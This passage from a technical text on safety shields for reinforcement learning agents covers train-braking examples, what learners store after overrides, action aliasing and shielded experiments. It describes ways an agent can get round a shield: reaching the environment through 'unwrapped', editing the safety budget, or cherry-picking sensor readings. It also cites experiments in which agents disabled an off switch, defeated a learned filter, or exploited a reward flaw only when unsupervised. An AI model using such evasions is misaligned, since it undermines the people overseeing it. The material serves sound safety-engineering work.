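| 18 s | 612 m | 48 m/s | 900 m | permitted |
| 19 s | 662 m | 52 m/s | 1,000 m | rejected |
| 32 s | 1,000 m | 0 m/s | 1,000 m | rejected |

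The script brings the train to rest exactly at the stopping point, although it never once asks to brake.

The second agent tosses a coin every second to decide between accelerating and braking. Its train speeds up and slows down erratically, but D still never exceeds 1,000. In this example D is always a multiple of 4, and a train at rest at 996 metres or less may still accelerate. The train therefore keeps moving forward until it too stands at exactly 1,000 metres.

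The third agent is a saboteur that has read the shield's code and tries to make the train overshoot. The shield keeps D at or below 1,000 whatever sequence of requests the saboteur sends. The saboteur can still cause harm that the safety condition does not cover, such as parking the train halfway and blocking the line, or switching between full acceleration and full braking while passengers are standing.

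An adversarial agent behind an adaptive shield also chooses the inference actions. It can waste the whole budget on one useless bound, which leaves the shield restrictive but safe. If it knows the true slope, it can recognise a bound that is too low and accelerate when it is unsafe to do so. The theorem covers this case because its proof counts every wrong bound as a failure, whether or not an accident follows.

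The agent can also be a person. Aerospace engineers call such safety layers *run time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same design can be used with a learned controller. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) lists a neural network, a classical controller and a human operator as possible sources of the commands that a spacecraft's safety filter checks.

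The main benefit for engineers is that they can change the agent without a new safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification also gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, but they advise against using such a system as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself. The conditions described below support that advice.

### Why a list of permitted actions asks more of an agent

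Alshiekh and colleagues claim more cautiously that their guarantees are agnostic "to an extent" to the learning algorithm. They assume that the learner takes the shield's state as part of its input. Their convergence argument relies on this assumption, but safety does not depend on it if the shield replaces actions after the agent chooses them.

A shield that gives the agent a list of permitted actions works only if the agent chooses from that list. At 450 metres and 60 metres per second, the train's only permitted action is to brake. The script requests acceleration anyway, so another component has to block the request, and that component is a replacing shield. The same is true of a driver who reads the list on a display but controls the throttle.

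For a learning agent, an engineer can enforce the list of safe actions by building a mask into the agent, as Krasowski and colleagues describe. The guarantee then depends partly on code inside the agent, which someone has to add and check for each new agent. A shield that replaces unsafe actions needs only a proposed action from the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent rank several actions, but this is optional because their shield picks a safe action if the agent ranks no safe ones.

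In a third arrangement, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, place a *protocol program* between agent and environment, through which a human can change the actions, observations and rewards that pass between them. The human treats the agent as a black box. To block dangerous actions, the program withholds each rejected action from the environment, gives the agent a large negative reward and asks again in the same state until the agent proposes an action that passes.

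The method was tested with three quite different learning algorithms and needed no changes for any of them. In a simple ball-catching game, a program standing in for the human blocked any move that would take the paddle above a speed limit. Over 400,000 actions, the unprotected agent's total return was about five times worse than the protected agent's.

When the shield rejects an action, the wrapper asks the agent for another. This works in a game that pauses until it receives an action, but a train moving at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres if the agent takes a second to reconsider. If the agent is a script that always proposes the same rejected action, the loop never ends. The method guarantees that no rejected action takes effect. Unless the wrapper has a fallback action, it also needs an agent that eventually proposes a permitted one.

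Abel and colleagues also point out that when a designer treats the agent as a black box, the agent cannot ask the human informative questions, and the human cannot tailor advice to what the agent already knows. A shield has the same limitations, which affect how fast the agent learns but not whether it is safe.

Unlike a plain replacing shield, an adaptive shield requires the agent to supply an inference action as part of each action in the wrapped process. A human driver or an old controller supplies only "accelerate" or "brake", but the designer can pair such an agent with a simple inference policy and treat the two together as the agent.

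### The conditions

Instead of assumptions about how the agent works, the theorem has the three conditions given in the previous section: proved obligations, a compatible environment, and a safe start with correct initial bounds. The definitions behind it add three more:

- The software evaluates the same formulas as the proof.
- Every command that affects the environment passes through the wrapper, which issues an action in every control period.
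- The choice of readings, weights and failure probabilities does not depend on the errors in unused readings, and no reading contributes to bounds in more than one step.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the agent can act only through the wrapper, but in software it may have several other ways to act. For instance, Gymnasium wrappers give access to the environment inside them through an attribute called `unwrapped`. A neural network that only outputs "accelerate" or "brake" cannot use this attribute, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can. Such an agent might also be able to edit the stored budget. The designer can prevent both by running the shield as a separate process with its own permissions.

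Indirect effects count too. If the agent can send messages to the railway's scheduler, it may be able to get the stopping point moved so close that the train can't stop in time.

A shielded system may also accept commands from people. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a neural network controls a satellite through a safety filter that enforces 14 constraints. A human supervisor can adjust the filter's limits and send scripted commands that override the network. If the scripted commands in such a system bypass the filter, the guarantee does not cover them.

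The guarantee requires an action in every control period, because the proof for the train assumes that no period lasts longer than one second. Suppose the monitor permits acceleration at 823.5 metres and 30 metres per second, and the agent then takes two seconds to make its next request. If the train keeps accelerating, it reaches 891.5 metres at 38 metres per second and cannot stop before 1,072 metres. The wrapper should therefore treat a late request as a rejected one and execute the fallback action when the period ends. The guarantee then also covers slow agents and agents that crash.

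The guarantee requires a safe start. If an operator can switch the shield off, switching it back on counts as a new start, and the invariant must be checked just as it is for a call to `reset`. For example, if the shield takes over when the train is at 890 metres and travelling at 30 metres per second, it will brake immediately, but the train will still overshoot by 2.5 metres.

**The model must be correct.** If it is wrong, safety can depend on the agent. Suppose wet rails reduce the braking rate from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. A cautious driver who starts braking from 30 metres per second with 200 metres left stops with 50 metres to spare and may never notice the difference. The script uses every metre the monitor allows. If the rails turn wet when its train begins the final braking at the 662-metre mark, the train overshoots by about 113 metres. A learning agent rewarded for speed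 will tend to behave more like the script than the driver, so its training may lead it to the places where the model is wrong.

This is a particular problem for learned monitors. For environments with too many states to list, Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the human's decisions and then letting it take over from the human. To prevent every catastrophe, the classifier has to recognise every catastrophic action. But as the agent's behaviour changes, so do the situations the classifier has to judge, so good results with one agent may not carry over to another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. It also shows that learning algorithms respond to overrides in different ways, which the next section covers. If a monitor's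 guarantee has been proved, it holds regardless of these responses, as long as the monitor's model is correct.

### Why the agent must not see unused readings

The condition on readings exists because an agent that knew their values could choose the ones that suit it, so Feng and colleagues keep the values out of the history. Choosing readings this way is equivalent to *p-hacking* in science, where researchers run many analyses and report only the one that came out well.

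Suppose that each of 100 independent upper bounds on the same slope is wrong with probability 0.01. The probability that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that could compute all 100 bounds privately could submit only the lowest, which is the most favourable. The lowest bound is wrong exactly when at least one of the 100 is wrong, which happens with probability 63 per cent, yet the shield would deduct only 0.01 from the budget. If the agent had to request all 100 through the shield, the deductions would add up to 1, correctly showing that no guarantee is left.

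Averaging does not protect against this. Suppose the agent uses the poor sensor (σ = 1 m/s²) on level track, where the true value of f is 0, and can look at 100 readings before choosing 50. For 50 readings and ε = 10⁻⁷, the noise margin is about 0.74. If the agent picks the 50 lowest readings, their average is typically about −0.8, so the upper bound is about −0.06. The bound is then wrong more than half the time, although it should fail only once in ten million times. The margin formula is valid only if the errors in the chosen readings average out around zero, which requires the agent to choose without knowing them.

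The framework enforces this by computing each bound in two stages. It first turns the inference action into a formula with blanks, such as 0.3 times the adjusted reading from period 2 plus 0.7 times the one from period 5, plus the margin for ε = 10⁻⁸. The shield fills in the values only in the second stage, when the agent can no longer change the weights or ε.

Several formulas can safely share a reading within one step, since the agent commits to all the formulas before the shield uses any values. Sharing readings across steps is unsafe because each step's result reveals information about the readings it used. The agent sees the new bound and knows the margin, so it can often work out the average of those readings.

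Hiding the bound from the agent would not prevent this selection, because the agent could infer from the train's speed whether the readings were favourable. Suppose the train is travelling at 30 metres per second with 274 metres left, and the agent requests acceleration together with a bound from 20 readings at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸. In the example from the previous section, the monitor permits acceleration at this distance only if the readings average zero or less. One second later, on level track, the train is travelling at 34 metres per second if the monitor permitted acceleration and 26 if it did not. If the agent could reuse the readings, it could test one batch after another over several steps, then request a new bound from the favourable batches alone.

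An agent can learn its inference policy from experience without breaking the rule. It may learn over thousands of episodes that large batches work well with a poor sensor. This gives it no information about the errors in readings it has not yet used, because those errors are independent of everything it has seen.

### Agents with their own sensors

An agent with its own access to the shield's sensor falls outside the theorem. This is an inference from the definitions in Feng and colleagues' paper, which does not state it. The guarantee holds however the agent is implemented, as long as it chooses actions in the wrapped process using only the states it has observed and perhaps random numbers unrelated to the sensor's errors. An agent that also receives the raw readings has information that no state of the process contains. Given that information, the probability that an action a produces a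 wrong bound may be far higher than c(a), so the sum at the start of this section no longer limits the risk.

Extra information is harmful only if it concerns the errors in unused readings. A track map is harmless because it describes only the slope, and a second sensor with independent errors is also harmless. A second sensor on the same mounting may be harmful, since the same vibration could disturb both sensors. People can also leak information, for example if a developer looks at stored readings and then adjusts the weights the shield will apply to them.

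If the designer cannot keep the readings from the agent, the designer can instead fix the inference policy in advance. This policy sets when the shield computes a bound, how it weights the readings and how much budget it uses, so the agent chooses only the control action. Feng and colleagues tested policies of this type, which average all available readings at fixed intervals and use a fixed amount of budget each time. For the train on hilly track, which can take a reading in every period, the error in each average then has the distribution the margin assumes, whatever the agent knows.

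A fixed schedule is not enough if the agent controls which readings exist. The robot looking for the bridge takes readings only while its lamp is on. Their values have to stay hidden from this robot, because otherwise it could switch the lamp off after a run of favorable readings, and a policy that averages all available readings would then use a biased sample.

Using a fixed policy need not reduce performance much. In the train experiments, the best fixed schedule for each kind of track did about as well as the learned inference policy. However, the designer has to know roughly how irregular the track is and how noisy the sensor is in advance to choose that schedule.

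## What a learning agent learns when its actions are overridden

A shield keeps the train safe whatever its agent learns, but the agent still has to learn how to reach the station on time. Most learning algorithms do this from records of past steps, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the shield overrides the agent, the designer has to decide whether to record the action the agent chose or the one the shield substituted.

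### What to store after an override

Suppose the train is on level track at 850 metres, travelling at 30 metres per second, and the agent asks to accelerate. The shield brakes instead, and a second later the train is at 878 metres, doing 26 metres per second. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record such a step:

- Store the proposed action. The record contains "accelerate", together with the reward and next state that braking produced.
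- Store the proposed action with a penalty. The record is the same except for a lower reward.
- Store the executed action. The record contains "brake".
- Store both. The agent keeps one record with "accelerate" and a penalty, and another with "brake".

A record with "accelerate" is accurate for the shielded environment, and one with "brake" is accurate for the original environment.

Feng and colleagues store the proposed action. This suits their definition of the shield as part of the environment, because the learning algorithm then needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues store the executed action and suggest storing both as an option. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, also recommends storing the executed action and lists training on proposed actions as a common reason why a *critic*, the part of a learning algorithm that estimates how good an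 action is, learns wrong values.

These recommendations conflict partly because critics serve different purposes. A critic that predicts the physical effect of an action needs the executed action, while a critic that the agent uses to decide what to propose needs the proposed action. Bista suggests logging the size of the correction along with the executed action, which lets a designer recover the proposed action later.

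Krasowski and colleagues tested the four options mainly on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone that has to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each, and two kinds of shield. One replaced a rejected action with a random permitted one, and the other replaced it with the closest permitted one, a method called projection.

With both shields, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. The reward was also higher than the average for the unshielded agents. Without the penalty, storing the proposed action worked much worse with projection than with random replacement. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the proposed one, helped with projection but reduced performance with random replacement.

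The last result probably comes from a mismatch between the records and the policy. *On-policy* algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy. Suppose that in 100 proposals at 850 metres, the policy proposes to accelerate 99 times and to brake once. If the agent stores executed actions, all 100 records contain "brake". Projection usually changes an action less than random replacement does, so the executed action is more likely to be one the policy could have proposed. Performance dropped most visibly with the on-policy algorithm PPO. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing only executed actions with these, and using the penalty wherever possible.

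A small constant penalty was enough in their tests, but they warn that other tasks may need careful tuning and that the penalty could fail altogether. Hovering is also a favourable case because the quadrotor is safest near its goal. A fast train has to brake as late as the shield allows. If its agent is unsure where that limit is, a large penalty could teach it to brake too early.

### An example with one state

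A small example shows how the choice of what to record can go wrong. It has one state, and each run lasts one step. Action a is safe and earns 1. The shield rejects action b and executes a fallback c, which earns 0. The agent estimates each action's value as the average reward recorded for it, and always proposes the action with the highest estimate. An action with no records has an initial estimate of 2. Designers often choose such optimistic initial estimates to make an agent try every action.

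| Stored when the agent proposes b | Later estimate of b | What the agent ends up proposing | Reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| b with reward 0 | 0 | a | 1 |
| b with reward 0 and a penalty of 0.5 | −0.5 | a | 1 |
| c with reward 0 | 2 | b | 0 |
| b with the penalty, and c with reward 0 | −0.5 | a | 1 |

If the agent stores only the fallback action, it never records b, so its estimate of b stays at 2. No other action can match that estimate, so the agent proposes b forever, staying safe but earning nothing. Random exploration does not help, because trying a again only confirms that a is worth 1.

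An initial estimate of 0 would solve the problem here, provided the agent explores enough to try a. However, a neural network extrapolates from similar cases instead of starting with a separate estimate for each action. A network that has learned that accelerating is good at 800 metres will probably predict the same at 850 metres, where the shield never lets the train accelerate. If the agent stores only executed actions, no record will correct this prediction.

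A designer who wants to store executed actions can avoid the problem with a mask that makes the agent compare only permitted actions and ignore the estimate of b. The shield can instead use the agent's estimates. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests replacing a rejected action with the permitted action that has the highest estimate, and judges performance by the return of the agent and shield together. In the example, the agent would propose b forever, but the shield would execute a, so together they would earn 1 in every run.

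The penalty does not change the agent's final choice in this example. It would matter if the fallback also earned 1, because a and b would then be equally good without the penalty.

### Which algorithms learn to ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt use a *modified-action Markov decision process* (MDP) to study how overrides affect learning. It extends an ordinary MDP with P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent follows policy π. In the one-state example, if the agent proposes b with probability p and a otherwise, the environment executes c with probability p and a otherwise.

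Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. It can describe unintended changes too, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out commands reliably.

Langlois and Everitt then work out what several learning algorithms aim for in such a process if they record the executed action. Three of them keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm moves this estimate towards a target:

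| Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′ | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed in s′ | allows for later ones, but not for one at the current step |
| Evolution strategies | none; they compare the total rewards of whole policies | adapt to them fully |

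Q-learning ignores overrides because its target does not include P_A. Each record describes a real effect of the executed action, and the maximum is taken as if the agent could choose any action in the next state. If learning succeeds, the agent learns the best policy for an environment with no overrides. Virtual Sarsa is also meant to learn this policy, because it draws the next action from the policy before any override.

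Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment actually executes next, so its estimates include the effect of later overrides. However, it chooses its current action as if that action will take effect. Its equations do not always have a solution, and when they have none, the proof that it converges does not apply.

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but has the same objective as Q-learning, which is off-policy. It is therefore a counterexample to an earlier study's suggestion that only off-policy algorithms ignore overrides.

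The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who intervenes only occasionally may allow this, but a shield never executes the actions it rejects. In the one-state example, Q-learning with executed actions therefore keeps its initial guess for the value of b. With several states, the error spreads because the target uses the highest estimate in the next state. An overestimated action there also makes every action that leads to that state look better than it is.

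#### Experiments with a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment where the reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other place. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place.

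If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3. The last column of the table gives the average reward per run under these rules.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
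| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa avoided this by choosing the simulation, but an agent that always chose reality and completed the task properly would have had an average reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

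Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignore overrides, did well in one further environment and badly in another. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment often replaces its actions with random ones. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

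A designer can get the desired behaviour in both environments by changing which action the agent records. If Q-learning stores the intended action instead of the executed one, it treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when an override depends on the state and on what the agent does there. The shields for the train meet this condition, but the supervisor who simulates the policy elsewhere does not.

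On a train with a proved shield, it is useful for the agent to adapt to overrides. An agent that stores the actions it proposes can learn that the shield will brake at 850 metres and plan its speed accordingly. When a human sometimes stops the train, the designer may prefer an algorithm that ignores overrides, so that the agent has no incentive to avoid the human.

### When different proposals have the same effect

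Storing the proposed action can cause its own problem when actions are continuous. In an earlier example of a train with a continuous throttle, the monitor permitted any acceleration up to about 0.92 metres per second squared when the train was at 850 metres and moving at 30 metres per second. A shield that uses projection executes 0.92 whether the agent proposes 1, 2 or 4, so all three proposals lead to the same next state and reward.

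Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It matters most for *actor–critic* algorithms, which train two neural networks together. The actor chooses an action, the critic estimates its value, and the algorithm adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for every proposal between 0.92 and 4, so a small change within that range doesn't raise it. If the best command is 0.5 and the actor proposes 3, the algorithm gets no signal to change the proposal, and the train keeps accelerating at 0.92.

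When a shield overrides an agent that issues several commands at once, the agent loses only part of the information. A quadrotor, for example, has separate commands for thrust and tilt, so its permitted actions form an area. For overridden actions, the critic's estimate does not change at right angles to the area's boundary, but it can still change along the boundary.

The projection can be part of the environment or the last stage of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. Aliasing, however, affects learning differently in each.

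If the projection is in the environment, the critic has to learn its effect from data. The critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors may leave enough of a slope for learning to continue. If the projection is inside the policy, the algorithm calculates exactly how changing the proposed action changes the executed action. Pushing the proposal further beyond the boundary does not change the executed action, so the derivative in that direction is zero, however accurate the critic is.

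For some algorithms, the two designs are equivalent. A2C samples its actions from a distribution and uses a critic that rates states instead of actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that every A2C update is identical in both designs if training starts from the same point. TD3's updates differ between the designs because it has a deterministic policy and a critic that rates actions.

The experiments tested both algorithms on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, controlling a building's energy system, and moving a point to a goal around obstacles. A2C gave the same results whether the projection was in the environment or inside the policy, as expected from the proof. TD3 did clearly better with the projection in the environment on three of the tasks, and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several TD3 training runs failed to converge with the projection inside the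 policy.

#### Penalties that point the right way

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues subtract w(u − ũ)² from the reward, where u is the proposed command, ũ is the executed one and w is a weight. With several commands, they add up the squared differences. With w = 0.1, the train's penalty is about 0.95 for a proposal of 4 and about 0.12 for a proposal of 2. The critic's estimate now rises as the proposal approaches the permitted range. A constant penalty would not have this effect, because it would lower the value of 2 and 4 equally.

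If the projection is inside the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not remove the zero from the gradient calculation. The squared correction can instead be added to the actor's loss, which pushes the proposed action to the edge of the permitted range but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties, which can also move proposed actions into the interior of the range.

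With the better of these two remedies, TD3 with the projection inside the policy did at least as well on every task as TD3 with the projection and a penalty in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The second critic worked better on the three tasks where safety and performance largely agree. On the obstacle task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best actions tend to lie on the boundary and the simpler remedy was enough.

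The weight w also matters, since large penalties in the environment sometimes reduced performance considerably on the pendulum. On the obstacle task, A2C did slightly worse with any of the remedies than with none. A designer could therefore start with the projection in the environment without a penalty, and add one only if the agent keeps proposing actions far outside the permitted range.

### Does shielding reduce performance?

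A common objection to shields is that they make an agent worse at its task. The agent can't use the actions the shield rejects, and the overrides may disrupt its learning. Oh and colleagues answer this objection with a theorem about filtered MDPs, their name for shielded environments. It has three parts:

- Safety. Whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces, the system stays in Ω*, the largest set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever.
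- Convergence. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- Optimality. If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve in the original environment.

Convergence still requires the algorithm's other conditions, such as trying every action often enough. An agent that stores its proposals can meet this condition, because it can propose every action. If it stores only executed actions, rejected actions never appear in its records, as in the one-state example.

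The third part requires a perfect filter, which leaves safe actions unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered MDP is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action in the original environment. The equations for the highest achievable return are the same in both cases, and discounting ensures that they have only one solution.

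#### The price of safety and the price of caution

The theorem compares the shielded agent with the best *safe* policy, but an unsafe policy may still achieve a higher return. The earlier example with three cells and a cliff, where "right" occasionally moves the agent two cells, shows how. Suppose "stay" gives a reward of 0 in cell 0, 1 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2, while "right" gives no reward and a fall ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent starts in cell 0.

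| Filter | Best policy | Expected return | Probability of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | go right until cell 2, then stay | 14.9 | 9% |
| Perfect filter | go right once, then stay | 9.9 | 0 |
| Cautious filter that also rejects "right" in cell 0 | stay | 0 | 0 |

The requirement never to risk a fall causes the drop from 14.9 to 9.9, which any method that meets it will incur, with or without a filter. The further drop from 9.9 to 0 comes entirely from the cautious filter and adds no safety.

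With a cautious filter, the first two parts of the theorem can still hold, as long as the filter does not change over time and always keeps the agent in a safe set. The proof of the third part fails because the filter also changes some safe actions. Fewer safe actions can then be executed, so the agent can converge to the best policy in the filtered MDP and still fall far short of the best safe policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also warns that an agent behind a poorly designed shield may become too conservative because it never experiences some parts of the state space.

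This applies to adaptive shields too, because their margins for noise and distance usually rule out some safe actions even after many measurements. Whether losing those actions matters depends on the task. A train that has to brake a few metres early is only slightly delayed, but the robot in the bridge experiment cannot cross at all with loose bounds.

#### Results with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with the car and the two filters described in an earlier section. Besides the goal task, the car had to circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained it using the SAC algorithm with no filter, the simulation-based filter, or the neural-network filter. They also tested CPO, which limits the expected amount of violation instead of blocking violations.

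On the goal task, both filtered agents performed about as well as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less reward within the same 100,000 steps, but reached a similar level when it trained for longer. On the circling task, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned faster than the others and reached a clearly higher return, probably because this task rewards speed close to a wall. Unfiltered agents often hit the wall, which ends the run for SAC, while the filtered agent spends its training on driving. The filter had less effect on learning speed in the goal task, where the shortest path is often free of obstacles.

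These results show that a filter need not reduce performance, but they are not a direct test of the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The car's fallback manoeuvre came from a neural network that had trained for 2 million steps beforehand. The comparison of learning speed excludes this earlier training, so an engineer who needs a filter for only one task may not save any time overall. The same filter can serve other tasks if the car and the safety rules stay the same.

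Other experiments also suggest that shields often help learning. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, shielded agents received more reward at the start of training and converged about as fast as unshielded ones or faster. A shielded agent has fewer actions to explore and does not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid accidents. However, Krasowski and colleagues note that an unshielded agent may learn more about how the environment behaves by trying unsafe actions.

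### Removing the shield after training

A policy that was safe throughout its training may be dangerous without its shield. In the cliff example, the shielded agent has no reason to prefer "stay" to "right" in cell 2. If it chooses at random between equally good actions, it proposes "right" half the time. Without the shield, each of these proposals sends the agent over the cliff.

The script from the previous section, which always requests acceleration, is an extreme case. Without the shield, its train passes the 1,000-metre mark after about 22 seconds, travelling at 89 metres per second. A learning agent could learn a similar policy, because the shield does the braking and the agent loses nothing by requesting acceleration.

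Markgraf and colleagues illustrate how action aliasing can produce such a policy. They trained a critic for a single state of the quadrotor and then updated a policy 50 times, with the projection as part of the environment. The policy's proposed actions never reached the permitted range. The projection would have kept the quadrotor safe, but without it the policy would have executed an unsafe action in that state.

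Training with a penalty should make the policy less dependent on the shield, but it does not guarantee that the policy will propose only permitted actions. The choice of record does not solve this problem either, because the shield never executes a rejected action and so no record shows what that action would have done. The agent's only evidence that the action is bad is the penalty or the return from the fallback, and that return may be good.

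Langlois and Everitt discuss a related case where a supervisor overrides an agent during training but not afterwards, for example to keep a self-driving car on the road. They argue that the agent should not learn to rely on these interventions. Q-learning with executed actions is a natural candidate because it aims for the policy that is best without overrides. But its convergence proof no longer applies if the supervisor blocks every attempt to leave the road, because the car never experiences the consequences of leaving.

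An engineer who wants to run the policy without its shield has to show that the policy is safe on its own. It is sufficient that the policy's proposed action passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. The shield would then never intervene, so removing it would change nothing. This condition is hard to prove for a large neural network with continuous inputs, and a long test without overrides covers only the states it reached.

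Oh and colleagues recommend running the trained policy with the same filter it had during training, because both their optimality result and the system's safety depend on it. If a more restrictive shield is installed later, the train remains safe, but its policy may be poorly suited to the new limits. If the new shield is more permissive, the policy may not use the extra freedom until it is retrained.

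## Testing a shield and reading the results

A proof can establish that a shielded agent is safe, but only an experiment can measure how well the agent performs its task with the shield in place. Feng and colleagues ran such experiments on four simulated tasks. Their design is a good one to follow because it separates the effect of having a shield from the effect of letting the shield adapt.

### Four tasks and three agents

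Each task hides something different from the shield:

- A train climbs the same hill in every episode. The slope is unknown.
- A train meets a new track in every episode. Some of these tracks are irregular and the sensor is precise, while others are smooth and the sensor is poor.
- A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position is unknown.
- An aircraft will meet another in 40 seconds and has to avoid it. The other aircraft's future path is unknown, and so is whether it follows the avoidance rules.

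All the agents learned with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps up to a million past steps and learns from them repeatedly. They trained for 80,000 steps on the hill and 400,000 steps on the other tasks, then ran for another 10,000 steps as a test. Feng and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and report the averages.

The experiments compared at least three agents on every task. The first had an adaptive shield, the second a fixed shield, and the third no shield. The second and third agents also had an inference module, which computed bounds from measurements and added them to the agent's observations, but neither agent had a shield that used them.

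This detail makes the comparison fair, because an agent that knows the slope can time the train's braking better, with or without a shield. If only the adaptive agent had received the bounds, a higher return might have come from that knowledge rather than from a more permissive shield.

### Returns and crashes

Neither shielded agent crashed on any task, in training or testing. The table gives the average test returns and the unshielded agent's crashes.

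| Task | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive | Return, non-adaptive | Unshielded crashes in training | Unshielded crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, smooth tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

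Returns are easier to interpret when converted into the units of the task. On the hill, the train earns 10 for stopping in the right place and loses 0.05 for every second before that. If every run succeeds, the adaptive shield's return of 7.0 means a journey of about 60 seconds. That is shorter than the 90 seconds with the non-adaptive shield, but nearly twice the 34 seconds without a shield.

This conversion doesn't work on the new tracks, because the train also earns 0.1 there for every step that ends with some safety budget left, which is more than it loses for the delay. Reporting journey times would avoid the problem.

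The aircraft results show why return is a poor measure of safety. The return is 6.6 with the adaptive shield and 6.7 without it, but the unshielded aircraft collided 25 times in 10,000 steps, or in one of every ten 40-step test episodes. A collision lowers the return by 40 points compared with a safe passage, or about 4 points per episode on average. The unshielded agent made up the difference elsewhere, presumably by staying closer to its planned altitude. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion from its lava experiments.

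Three seeds are enough to show the large differences but not the small ones. On irregular tracks, the gap between 9.1 and 5.8 is many times the variation between seeds. The robot's return was 4.2 with the adaptive shield (standard deviation 0.7) and 3.9 without one (standard deviation 0.4), which is too small a difference to show that the shield improved it.

Feng and colleagues also tested parts of the shield separately. With the poor sensor, a fixed policy that computed a bound at every step earned 6.4, while one that waited for 20 readings earned 8.7 and the learned policy earned 9.1. With the precise sensor, the fixed policies earned 9.6 and 8.5, so the learned policy's 9.1 was slightly below the better one. On the hill, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Chebyshev's reduced the return from 7.0 to 5.4, which cancelled the whole benefit of adapting.

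The unshielded agent may take unsafe actions, so its return is not a fair target for a safe agent. A better target, missing here, is the return under a shield that knows the true slope from the start. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes this kind of *oracle shield*, and its adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations as the oracle in most environments. On the hill, an oracle would show how much of the remaining 26 seconds comes from staying safe and how much comes from uncertainty about the slope.

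### Evidence about another aircraft

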